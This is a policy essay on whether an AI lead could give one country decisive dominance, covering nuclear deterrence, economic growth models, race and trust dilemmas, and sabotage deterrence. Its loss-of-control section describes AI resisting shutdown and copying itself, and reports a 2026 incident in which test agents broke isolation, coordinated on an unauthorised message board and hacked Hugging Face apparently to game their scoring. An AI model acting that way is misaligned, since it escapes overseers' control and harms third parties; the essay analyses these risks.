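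Nuclear-armed states can fight and coerce each other. Fearon compares a conflict between them to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war, so a weaker country can prevail if it cares more about the outcome. An AI lead could still matter a great deal in such a contest. For example, better targeting might help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. But winning disputed territory falls far short of dominating a rival, which would mean imposing terms even on matters the rival would risk nuclear war over. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI concludes that the winner of the race will not "rule the world" if AGI leaves deterrence intact.

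### Finding every weapon

To disarm a nuclear power by force, an attacker would have to destroy nearly all of its weapons before it could launch them. Strategists call this a splendid first strike. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could make one possible, with sensor networks that locate submarines and mobile launchers and swarms of tiny drones that sabotage weapons behind enemy lines. "Superintelligence Strategy" (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, likewise suggests that superintelligent AI could create opportunities for a disarming strike, according to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*.

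Submarines are probably the hardest weapons to find. Seawater blocks radar, so navies mostly have to listen for them, and modern submarines are quiet enough that they sometimes collide underwater. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment said AI might help by combining faint signals from sonar, from detectors that register a steel hull's effect on the local magnetic field, and from radar satellites that pick up a submarine's wake. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) adds satellites that fire pulses of light into the sea, which in clear weather might detect even a stationary submarine within 200 metres of the surface. Underwater drones could then follow the submarines the satellites found.

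Each of these methods has a countermeasure. A navy can play recordings of a submarine through underwater speakers, jam the sensors or keep its submarines close to home, where it can protect them more easily. Most underwater drones can't operate for long, and a rival can sabotage sensors in contested waters. Fearon relays a suggestion that countries worried about detection at sea could move their missile submarines to Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai.

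Defenders do not always respond in time. From the 1960s to the 1980s the US Navy was fairly good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through a narrow gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to reach the open Atlantic. The Soviet Union was slow to adapt, though according to Winter-Levy the American advantage never came close to allowing a first strike that would have left the Soviets unable to retaliate.

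Mobile launchers, the large trucks that Russia and China use to move missiles between hiding places, look more vulnerable. The United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine, and machine learning is good at finding patterns in such data. AI could be useful even without pinpointing a launcher. In most published models of an attack on mobile launchers, the attacker bombards the whole area where a launcher might be, so narrowing that area reduces the number of warheads needed for each target.

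But many of the best defences are cheap and simple. A country can hang netting over its roads, build decoy trucks or drive its launchers faster. In a crisis it could also attack the satellites. So a follower may be able to protect its launchers without matching the leader's AI.

The attacker also has very little room for error. Suppose a country has 300 weapons in separate places and the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each. On average three survive, and the chance of destroying all of them is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 per cent. Even with a 99.9 per cent chance against each weapon, the chance of destroying them all is only about 74 per cent. These figures assume that each attempt succeeds or fails independently. In practice, missing one submarine could leave as many as 200 warheads intact, by Winter-Levy's figure.

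Fearon argues that a splendid first strike would depend on thousands of uncertain steps that nobody could rehearse under real conditions, so even a very capable AI could not reliably estimate the chances of success. Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, goes further and argues that combining all the sensor data may be beyond any computer, though Winter-Levy is not sure he would go that far. Geist also expects AI to make military deception more effective, which would help the side hiding its weapons.

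Strategists disagree about whether an attacker must stop every retaliatory weapon to win. Most academic theorists hold that if even a tenth of Russia's or China's weapons got through, the destruction would be too great to call the result a victory. A rival view, long part of American policy, is that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. On that view, AI could make American threats more believable even if it did not make a splendid first strike possible. A lead in AI is more likely to matter in this way, but the president would still have to be willing to lose two cities.

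### Stopping the weapons that survive

Missile defence could stop some of the weapons that survived a first strike. If the strike in the example above destroyed 99 per cent of the weapons and the defence stopped 90 per cent of the rest, each of the original weapons would have a one in a thousand chance of getting through. The combination is more dangerous than either system alone because neither has to be perfect if both are very good.

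A defence that good is still a long way off. It would have to detect a launch, track perhaps hundreds of missiles moving at 20 times the speed of sound and destroy them, all in less than half an hour. According to Winter-Levy, the United States is considering spending about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's long-range missiles but could not stop Russia's. Better software could help tell warheads from decoys, but it would have to learn from data on the rival's decoys, which the rival has every reason to hide or falsify.

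A rival could also bypass missile defences. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a range of thousands of miles. Fearon suggests that a desperate country might smuggle small nuclear devices into its enemy's cities, much as criminals smuggle drugs. To reliably detect every such attempt, an AI would need capabilities well beyond better missile defence.

Pimpale makes the most developed case that AI could overcome the deterrent anyway. He argues that a disarming strike has been too expensive rather than physically impossible. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, so the country building missiles can always overwhelm the defence. If AI let the leader build interceptors for $100,000 while the follower still paid $1 million for a missile, the leader would have the advantage. It could then afford tens of thousands of interceptors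 in orbit and dense networks of surveillance satellites.

On these illustrative figures, the cost of interceptors would have to fall a hundredfold. Pimpale forecasts that AI could cut the cost of military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s. A tenfold fall would bring the cost of an interceptor down to that of a missile, and the rival could still add decoys that cost far less than either.

Pimpale's evidence for a tenfold fall in costs is also incomplete. He examines the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, where research and administration make up roughly 50 to 70 per cent of spending. If AI did all of that work for nothing, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. To reach a factor of ten, the cost of making and launching the rockets would also have to fall by about 70 to 80 per cent. Pimpale notes that some of this cost is also engineers' time, and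 that components are often expensive because of research and testing. For example, a satellite's star tracker, which measures its orientation, can cost over $100,000 although its parts may cost only a few thousand. This makes a large fall in costs plausible but doesn't establish a tenfold one.

### Disabling the rival through its computers

A cyberattack could in principle neutralise a deterrent without finding any submarines. A nuclear force depends on command systems that warn of an attack, help leaders decide what to do and carry their orders to the crews. The United States has more than 150 of these systems. Winter-Levy considers cyber operations the most plausible way for AI to weaken them, but also the hardest to assess, because the systems' vulnerabilities are secret. AI could also help the defender find and repair weaknesses.

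Fearon recommends cutting the critical parts of the command system off from outside networks and using printed tables of random codes for messages that must travel by radio. He also notes that a cyberattack would disable a command system only temporarily. An attacker who shut down China's communications for a few hours would still have to complete the difficult search described above and destroy China's weapons, or overthrow its government, before service returned.

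Some countries have prepared for the complete loss of their leadership. British missile submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister that may order the crew to retaliate if Britain has been destroyed. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system called Dead Hand that could trigger retaliation automatically. An attacker would have to defeat these arrangements too. It could not safely test its software against the real networks, because a rival that discovered the intrusion might take it for the start of a nuclear attack.

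Fearon admits he has no answer to an AI that could quickly brainwash or blackmail the people who run the system. He adds that if such an AI existed, nuclear weapons might not be among the world's five most serious problems. His defence of deterrence therefore covers very good sensors, missiles and hacking, but not near-universal control of human minds.

A country could also attack power stations, banks and factories and threaten to keep them shut until its rival gave in. But the victim would still have its nuclear weapons and could threaten to use them if its survival were at stake. Winter-Levy describes the record of cyber operations and economic sanctions against nuclear-armed states as "extremely mixed, to put it very generously".

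### When countermeasures come too late

Most of these replies depend on the rival having time to respond. For Winter-Levy, the question is whether AI progress becomes a military advantage faster than other states can adapt. If an intelligence explosion took AI from below human ability to far above it within months, the United States might be able to exploit China's vulnerabilities before China had built its decoys or repaired its networks.

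How much warning the rival gets depends on how the leader gains its advantage. Other countries would notice if the leader launched thousands of satellites or placed sensors throughout the ocean, but they might not notice if it found a much better way to analyse data it already collected. A sudden advantage in finding mobile launchers is therefore easier to imagine than sudden mastery of missile defence.

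Even after such a breakthrough, the government would have to decide whether to trust it. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official who took part in the same interview, imagines someone telling the president that an AI knows with complete certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons are. To act on that, the president would have to risk the country's cities on a claim that nobody could test. A very fast intelligence explosion would give the rival less time to prepare, but it would also give the leading country less time to learn whether its AI was right.

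### Outgrowing the rival

A country might become dominant through economic growth, without first attacking its rivals. Tom Davidson explores this possibility, with many caveats, in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). National economies have recently doubled about every 30 years. If two countries grow at the same percentage rate, their relative sizes stay the same. Davidson argues that this could change once AI and robots can do nearly all work, because a country could spend its output on more labour, which would produce more output, and growth would keep getting faster.

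Davidson models this with the equation Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t), where Y is a country's output, Y₀ its starting output, t the time and k a constant. The growth rate is k times Y, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. If two blocs start with 60 and 40 per cent of world output and do not trade with each other, the smaller will have grown only 2.5-fold by the time the larger has grown tenfold, and the larger will have 86 per cent of the total. When the larger has grown a hundredfold, its share will be about 98 per cent. The equation eventually produces infinite output, so at best it describes a period before physical limits take hold. Davidson also acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth significantly.

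Trade makes it harder for one country to outgrow the rest of the world. A country or alliance needs more than half of world output to begin with, because otherwise the other countries could trade together as a larger bloc and grow faster. The United States has about a quarter of world output, though it and its allies together already have more than half. Davidson thinks AI could take the United States past half on its own. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he estimates that a similar increase would give the United States about 70 per cent. That figure works if American output grows eightfold relative to everyone else's, since a share of a quarter cannot itself rise eightfold.

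No country makes everything it needs, so breaking off trade would reduce output at first. In Davidson's example, output falls to a third of its previous level in every country. He thinks a leading country might accept this if its economy were doubling every year or faster, or might avoid the shock by cutting trade gradually.

Davidson takes most seriously the objection that other countries would copy the leader's technology. AI companies would want to sell their services abroad, where many of the factories and workers that AI needs already are. An American AI might teach workers in a German factory to make advanced robots, and those robots would then make more robots in Germany. To prevent this, the US government would have to block sales that would enrich American companies. He concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a large, well-coordinated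 effort to stop its technology from spreading.

A reader of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* replied on the forum LessWrong that spies and imitators work at human speed, so a leader deep in an intelligence explosion might be far ahead by the time they had copied anything. This is plausible for software secrets but less so for goods, since a foreign company with its own advanced AI could quickly reverse-engineer an imported robot. The dispute is unresolved, and RAND notes that both sides often rely on intuition.

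Even this kind of lead might be temporary. Once the leader reached the limits of technology, its growth would slow, and others could catch up. Davidson suggests the leader could make its advantage permanent by claiming resources in space while it was ahead, because less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. He is unsure whether a country with 60 per cent of world output could take much more than 60 per cent of those resources.

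His analysis deliberately leaves out military intervention. A rival that had shrunk to 1 per cent of world output might lose nearly all its influence abroad and still be too dangerous to invade, as North Korea is now. That would fall short of complete domination. But extreme wealth could eventually change the military balance too. A country with 99 times its rival's output could afford to spend ten dollars for every dollar the rival spent on missiles, so it would not need Pimpale's cheap interceptors. It would still have to defend against submarines, torpedoes and smuggled bombs, and the rival would have anticipated all this.

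### From invention to usable power

New technologies have usually changed military power slowly. In "Engines of Power" (2023), Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe study general-purpose technologies, which have uses throughout an economy, with electricity as their main case. They argue that these technologies affect armed forces broadly but after long delays, often by making civilian industry more productive. Countries with a strong industrial base in the new technology gain the most. If AI follows this pattern, the country with the best models may not gain the most military power from them, and China's manufacturing strength could matter more than a few months' lead in software.

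Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official in the Biden administration, argued in *The Myth of the AI Race* (Foreign Affairs, January 2026) that neither country can achieve true technological dominance and that the two are not following the same path to leadership. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre count at least five races, including those to build better AI, to bring it into national security organisations and to bring it into the economy. Dan Wang, in the letter quoted by the Lowy Institute, concludes that the United States should build more power, revive its manufacturing and help companies and workers to use AI.

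Some military technologies spread quickly. Fearon notes that early use of drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine hold back Russian advances. But drones are comparatively cheap, and armies could add them to existing forces. A system for disarming a nuclear power would need many new technologies to work together.

AI could shorten the delays that Ding and Dafoe describe, especially in work that people now do at a desk. It could design weapons, write their software, plan production and prepare the paperwork that slows military contracts. Simulations could replace some tests and part of soldiers' training. If much of the delay since the age of electricity came from a shortage of engineers and managers, past delays could be a poor guide to future ones.

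Other steps are physical, such as mining and refining metals, building factories and power stations, making interceptors, launching satellites and putting sensors in the sea. Engineers also have to fly real missiles, because a simulation can only reflect what they already know. Robots could speed up much of this work, but someone has to build them first. Davidson estimates that soon after AGI, physical capital could double about once a year. At that rate, a thousandfold expansion would take about ten years. He now thinks faster doubling is more plausible if an intelligence explosion in software comes first, and he can imagine doubling times of weeks at the limits of technology.

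Organisational politics also causes delay. Fearon points out that even a brilliant design for a drone swarm requires thousands of decisions by people who want different things and know things they will not share. For example, an officer may defend an old programme because his career depends on it. A government could overcome such resistance by handing more decisions to AI, but it would then rely on untested systems in the area where mistakes do the most harm.

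### Two earlier leads

The American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted four years, as Graylin points out. During that time the Soviet Union tightened its hold on eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin. In August 1949 it tested its own bomb, which closely followed an American design that spies had passed on.

One explanation is that the United States held a decisive advantage and chose not to use it. According to Winter-Levy, American leaders did not think the public would tolerate a preventive nuclear attack, and they did not want another war or a reputation as the aggressor. Another explanation is that the advantage was never decisive. The United States had few bombs at first, its bombers would have had to reach targets deep inside the Soviet Union, and the Soviet army could have responded by overrunning western Europe.

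Both explanations probably contain some truth, and either one counts against the view that AGI would automatically bring dominance. But the comparison is weak in one respect, because the first atomic bomb did not make American physicists several times better at inventing the next weapon, and AI might help its owner in roughly that way. A country that is behind in AI might then have to copy a series of systems, each arriving faster than the last, rather than a single device as the Soviet Union did.

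The years after 1991 are a better test of how long broad superiority lasts. After the Soviet Union collapsed, no other country could match the United States in both wealth and military power, but this did not give Washington control over Russia, which kept its nuclear arsenal. The US economy is now about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States still has limited leverage over Russia on matters that Moscow considers vital. North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006, while the United States still had no equal. The United States also failed to impose its political aims on the Taliban after two decades of war, although the Taliban had no nuclear weapons.

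American primacy then shrank, mainly because China grew. According to the World Bank, China's economy at market exchange rates was about a sixteenth the size of America's in 1991 and about three-quarters the size thirty years later. Much of this was the catch-up growth that Davidson describes, in which a poorer country adopts technology that others have already developed. American companies profited from the trade that helped China catch up, and Washington supported that trade for most of the period. The case is good evidence that primacy erodes when the leader lets its technology spread, but it doesn't show how long a leader could stay ahead if it tried from the beginning to prevent that.

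### What dominance would require

To defeat a nuclear-armed rival by force, a country with a lead in AI would need a way to neutralize the rival's submarines, mobile launchers, silos and hidden weapons at nearly the same time. The method would have to be ready before the rival could adapt, or be so much cheaper than the countermeasures that adapting did not help. The leader would need good reason to believe the method would work, despite having no realistic way to test it. It would also have to be willing to act, or at least able to convince the rival that it was. Pimpale argues that accurate, low-yield warheads could reduce the deaths from a disarming strike from millions to tens of thousands, which might make a government more willing to strike, but only if it trusted the estimate. Afterwards the leader would have to stop the rival from rebuilding, and throughout it would have to remain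 in control of its own AI.

The economic route requires a bloc that has more than half of world output, grows faster as it gets larger, and keeps the technology from spreading for long enough. The rival would also have to accept its decline without using its nuclear weapons, and the leader would still need a way to neutralise those weapons if it wanted complete domination.

These conditions are not independent. An AI good enough to find submerged submarines would probably also be good at cyber operations, factory design and persuading a president. If superintelligence arrives quickly and works as its owners intend, the conditions are therefore more likely to all hold than you would estimate by multiplying a modest probability for each. But a lead of several months in models like today's would satisfy almost none of them.

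## How a rival would respond, and whether racing defeats its own purpose

A country that expected a rival to gain a decisive advantage would have strong reasons to prevent this, and the case for racing assumes that the country could not. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) grant what advocates of racing believe about superintelligence, but argue that anyone who holds those beliefs should not want a race.

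Katzke and Futerman start from two assumptions. The first is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. This would require a sudden leap in capability, since other states could match or interrupt gradual progress, and a way to defeat nuclear deterrents. The second is that states understand this and put their own survival first. Advocates of racing need both assumptions, because without the first there would be no decisive advantage to win, and without the second no rival would be trying to win it. Katzke and Futerman conclude that a race would risk war and loss of control over the AI, and that even a successful American project could undermine democracy at home.

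### Why a race could lead to war

If Chinese leaders believed that an American project would soon leave them defenceless, they might consider attacking it. An all-out attack on the United States would be suicidal, but they might judge that a limited one need not escalate. They could use cyber operations or conventional missiles against data centres and chip factories, but they would have to act before the project succeeded. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about a race to superintelligence in which countries that were falling behind regularly turned to direct military conflict.

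An American race to superintelligence might avoid provoking a Chinese attack in three cases. China might not grasp what superintelligence means, but then it would not be racing, and the United States would have nobody to beat. The United States might hide its project, but construction, energy use and the movements of researchers would probably give it away. Or China might think its own chances of winning were good enough that it didn't need to attack, but then the race would have to be very close, and the United States would have no spare time to spend on safety. Espionage does not solve the problem either. If China can steal the results, the American lead is worth little, and if it can't, it has more reason to attack.

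Rendall and colleagues doubt that a state would attack a nuclear power to stop it from developing superintelligence. The technology is still hypothetical, and policymakers may dismiss it as science fiction or see it as harmless. Rendall and colleagues cite Burdette and Demelash's working paper, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, on the conditions that might tempt a state to strike first. The newsletter Import AI, discussing RAND's work on the question, says a race does make war more likely "if people believe in powerful AI". Warning governments about superintelligence therefore carries a risk, since a government that took the warning seriously would have more reason to attack.

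Rendall and colleagues think the danger would be greatest if a rival's AI were visibly going through an intelligence explosion. States have accepted terrible risks before to avoid a shift in the balance of power. President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at "1 in 3 to even", according to AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security*. An AI race could also make a crisis over Taiwan more dangerous, because the island makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

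The risk of war depends on what the rival believes. There are good reasons to expect China's nuclear forces to survive an American lead in AI, but Chinese planners could not be sure. Nobody can count AI capabilities the way analysts count missile silos in satellite images, and a state might not know that hackers had already compromised its systems. A race could therefore cause a war even if neither country would have gained a decisive advantage.

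### When both countries could hold back

Many people who accept these dangers still think a race is inevitable, because each country would be better off racing no matter what the other did. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman think a race to superintelligence is instead a trust dilemma, in which each country would rather hold back as long as it expects the other to do the same. The table shows their payoffs next to those of a prisoner's dilemma that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use to represent the case for racing. Each pair of numbers gives the outcome's value to the United States first and to China second. The numbers are illustrative and only comparable within a column.

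| Outcome | Trust dilemma (US, China) | Prisoner's dilemma (US, China) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 10, 10 | 3, 3 |
| Only the US races | 2, 0 | 4, 0 |
| Only China races | 0, 2 | 0, 4 |
| Both race | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

An outcome is stable, or a Nash equilibrium, if neither country can do better by changing only its own choice. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual restraint is unstable because a country that starts racing raises its payoff from 3 to 4. In the trust dilemma, mutual restraint is stable because starting to race lowers a country's payoff from 10 to 2. But a race is also stable in the trust dilemma, since a country that stopped alone would fall from 1 to 0, so the two countries could end up in a race that neither wanted.

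How much trust the two countries need depends on the payoffs. Let p be the chance that China holds back. In the trust dilemma, restraint is worth 10p to the United States on average, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Restraint is better whenever p is above one in nine, which is why Katzke and Futerman say that verification could be far from perfect and still be enough. But if mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, the United States would need to think China more likely than not to hold back. In the prisoner's dilemma, no level of trust is enough, because racing is better for the United States even if China is certain to hold back.

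Katzke and Futerman assume that states mainly want to survive, but a government might prefer to win alone. Amodei and Aschenbrenner hope that an American lead would also protect or spread liberal democracy, and someone who shares that hope might value an American victory above a balance of power with China. The trust dilemma would then become a prisoner's dilemma, unless the risks of war and loss of control outweighed the appeal of winning.

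A country can also race out of fear. In one of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the United States thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it holds back, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build it, an outcome it considers as bad as losing control. A government that cares only about its own survival will build it, despite the risk to everyone. If verification, such as inspections, lowered the American estimate of China's chances to below 10 per cent, the United States would do better to hold back.

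Verification might help even in a prisoner's dilemma. If each country could detect cheating quickly and respond, neither could expect to race alone for long. They would then be choosing between mutual restraint and a race by both, and both prefer restraint. This only works if a country detects the cheating while it can still catch up, which an intelligence explosion would make harder.

Katzke and Futerman are optimistic that a project to build superintelligence could be detected. Satellites can see large data centres under construction, and auditors, whistleblowers and monitoring devices on chips could provide further evidence. Arms control often fails because the inspections needed to prove compliance would also expose military secrets. Katzke and Futerman expect this to be less of a problem for superintelligence, because a project to build it would look different from most civilian AI and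 nothing else in the economy would depend on it yet. They acknowledge that more efficient algorithms or training spread across many sites would make detection harder.

The claim that such a project would stand out is the weakest part of their reply. American companies already use their commercial models to speed up AI research, so superintelligence may be developed using the same data centres and products that people use every day. An inspector might have to find out what the AI in a data centre was working on, as well as how many chips the centre had. If so, a treaty would also need to limit ordinary frontier development. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) proposes halting dangerous advances while keeping access to current, safe applications.

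Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from the prisoner's dilemma and change two payoffs. They lower the payoff for racing together from 2 to 1 because of the risks of a race, and the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, the same as for mutual restraint, because they doubt that the winner would gain a decisive advantage. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But with these payoffs, racing is never worse than holding back and is better if the rival races, so a government with any doubt that its rival will hold back should still race. Their case therefore depends on their further claim that restraint makes the rival less likely to race, especially when combined with cooperation or deterrence.

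### Deterrence by sabotage

In "Superintelligence Strategy", Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose restraining rivals through the threat of sabotage, which does not depend on trust. They call the arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If a state tried to use AI to dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage its project. Knowing this, no state would try. Sabotage could begin with covert tampering and escalate to open cyberattacks on data centres, with missile strikes as a last resort. Hendrycks and his co-authors think MAIM is already the default, because the great powers have both the motive and the means to disable each other's projects.

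Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, list seven features that made nuclear deterrence effective and argue that MAIM lacks four of them. It has no clear red line, the threat is hard to see coming, its source may be hard to identify, and governments do not yet share an understanding of the rules. They are unsure about the other three: whether the means of retaliation would survive, whether retaliation would work, and whether states could keep control of the weapon itself. Some of their points build on a commentary by Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr.

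Sabotage might only delay a project. The owner could rebuild a destroyed data centre, move the work elsewhere or put its computers underground. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by a RAND analyst, argues that neither country can hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that better algorithms and chips would keep reducing the computing a project needs, until big data centres were no longer essential. They still see some value in a delay, because it would give people time to work on safety.

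A state also has to know when to strike. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that a standoff of this kind is stable only if each side can see what the other is doing and sabotage it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international halt to superintelligence, published David Abecassis's critique, *Refining MAIM*. It explains that the standoff requires a level of progress that outsiders can recognise and interrupt before smarter-than-human AI exists. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that such a level exists. If the United States advances in small steps, each may seem too minor to justify an attack.

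In a reply posted under their essay, a defender of MAIM suggests a red line: thousands of AIs doing AI research with no people involved. The defender argues that this stage would probably last months, long enough for a rival to notice and disrupt it. This line is clearer than "superintelligence", but companies may approach it gradually. Even with access to Anthropic's internal data, METR could only roughly estimate how much AI was contributing to the research there. A foreign intelligence service would have to make the same judgement without that access, and be confident enough in it to attack.

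Even a state that saw the danger clearly might not dare to strike. Wildeford and Delaney point to the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, which left open a nuclear response to a cyberattack that did enough damage. China might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. If American leaders expected that, they could treat the threat of sabotage as a bluff and carry on.

AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* replies that national security officials will understand the stakes. It adds that even a lead of months could grow dramatically once AI research no longer needs people, and expects the rival to see this as a threat to its existence. Even the leader's allies would have cause for alarm, since the leader could lose control of AI that was redesigning itself. This is a good reason to expect a strong reaction to an obvious intelligence explosion, but it doesn't solve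 the problem of recognising one in time.

Defenders of MAIM also argue that states should keep their AI projects vulnerable, for instance by concentrating their computing in a few places and not hardening it against attack. But to keep a lead, a country must stop rivals from stealing its models, and the security this requires would also block covert sabotage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if AI projects became resistant to both spies and hackers, rivals could stop them only with missiles. The security measures that protect a lead could therefore make war more likely.

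In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare defences against whatever its rivals' AI can do, rather than race or try to limit the pace of AI. These preparations would be useful whoever was ahead, and would alarm rivals less than an open attempt to win.

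### How competition erodes safety

A race can be dangerous even if nobody attacks anyone. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman showed why with a simple mathematical model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In the model, several teams try to build a powerful AI, and exactly one succeeds. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI then has a 1 − s chance of causing a disaster that ruins everyone.

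The model also includes enmity, e, which measures how much a team minds losing. A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner, a disaster is worth 0 to everyone, and a rival's safe victory is worth 1 − e. A team with an e of 0 does not care who wins as long as the AI is safe, while a team with an e of 1 considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows how capable the other is, and the leader is ahead by 0.3. If e is 1, the leader chooses a safety level of only 0.3, because at any higher level the follower could win by cutting safety and would have nothing to lose by trying. The chance of disaster is therefore 70 per cent. If e falls to 0.5, the leader can raise its safety level to 0.6. The follower could then overtake only with a safety level below 0.3, and the leader's victory is already worth 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.3, to the follower. The follower therefore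 gains nothing by overtaking, and the chance of disaster falls to 40 per cent. In general, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1.

More surprisingly, knowing each other's progress can make disaster more likely. Suppose capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and e is 1. If the teams know neither their own capability nor their rival's, each chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. If they know both, the average chance of disaster is about 67 per cent. If e is 0.5, the chances are zero and about 42 per cent, respectively. Teams that don't know the capabilities have to choose a safety level suited to an average race, but a leader who knows the race is close can work out how far to cut safety to stay ahead.

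This result does not necessarily contradict Katzke and Futerman's call for transparency, because in the model every team is already racing and cannot stop. Knowing that a rival has kept an agreement not to build superintelligence is different from knowing that it is a month behind. But if an agreement failed, what inspectors had learned about each side's capability could make the race that followed more reckless.

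The model also partly supports the case for racing, because a large lead gives the leader more time to be careful than a small one. Aschenbrenner likewise argues that the United States could "cash in" some of a healthy lead for safety work. But trying to build such a lead may prompt the rival to speed up, and the lead improves safety only if the leader is willing to give some of it up. Rendall and colleagues see little sign that the Trump administration cares whether superintelligence would do what its makers intend. The model also treats each country as a single team, whereas the United States has several competing companies, so beating China would not end the pressure to cut corners at home.

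### If neither country keeps control

Loss of control means people can no longer stop or redirect an AI that acts against their intentions. The country that built it would then have won the race without gaining the advantage. Rendall and colleagues list loss of control with two older dangers of an arms race, that the rival may win and that the race may cause a war.

The concern comes from how developers train AI. They reward a model for behaviour that looks like what they want, but many goals can produce the same behaviour, and the model may act differently in a new situation. Testing is an imperfect safeguard because frontier models can often tell when they are being tested. A superintelligence could be dangerous without hating anyone, because almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and without interference. It might therefore resist being switched off, copy itself to other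 computers or persuade people to help it.

Nobody knows how likely people are to lose control of the world to AI. Rendall and colleagues quote a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be very confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large risk to human survival or that it poses none. They also cite a survey from the same year, in which 40 per cent of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. That question covered AI short of superintelligence, so the result does not estimate the chance that people will lose control of the world.

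Katzke and Futerman take no position on the probability either, but they argue that the assumptions behind racing make the danger worse. An AI that could overpower every army would be catastrophic if it escaped control, and a leap too sudden for a rival to respond to would also leave its makers little time to adapt their safety methods. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write that if, for example, racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before the next arrives. They grant that more capable models can help with safety research, but a country in a race has a strong incentive to use those models to get further ahead.

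An incident in July 2026 showed that AI much weaker than superintelligence can escape its limits. OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, when they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part and that they communicated through an unauthorised message board, although OpenAI was supposed to have isolated them from each other. They seem mainly to have been trying to find out how the test would score them. According to OpenAI's report, the company did not realise that its agents were probably responsible until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

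The incident supports the concern that AI trained to earn a high score will break rules to get one, although these agents were not trying to seize power and OpenAI contained them once it knew. It also shows how loss of control could lead to war. If agents like these had broken into a Chinese laboratory, Beijing could have taken the break-in for American sabotage, and OpenAI would have needed days to find out what had happened.

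Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in a race might accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind. Neither rival gains if the other loses control of its AI, so both have an interest in preventing that. During the Cold War the United States told the Soviet Union about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, and Rendall and colleagues suggest that countries could similarly share AI safety methods. Sharing would be harder with AI, because methods that make a model more reliable can also make it more useful to an army.

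### What China is trying to do

Much of the case for racing assumes that China is already trying to reach superintelligence first. Rendall and colleagues, like Ó hÉigeartaigh, think this is far from clear. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that governments invest little in frontier AI, researchers still move between countries, and many of the best models are open-weight. They would expect a country in a real race to keep its best models and researchers to itself.

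China's official policy mainly emphasises adoption. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the party's top leadership body, that AI development should be strongly oriented towards applications. In August 2025 the State Council published its "AI Plus" plan to bring AI into industry, science, public services and everyday life. The plan targets more than 70 per cent adoption of smart devices and AI agents by 2027, and more than 90 per cent by 2030. If the government expected superintelligence to decide everything within a few years, it might have chosen different targets.

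Other evidence suggests that China may be pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI). In April 2023 the Politburo called for attention to the development of "general artificial intelligence". The Chinese phrase is the usual translation of AGI, though it can also mean AI with many uses. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that his company's aim is AGI, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described superintelligence as the goal beyond it. RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* says that leading companies in both countries are racing to achieve AGI. The Communist Party can direct China's companies, so their ambitions could become national policy.

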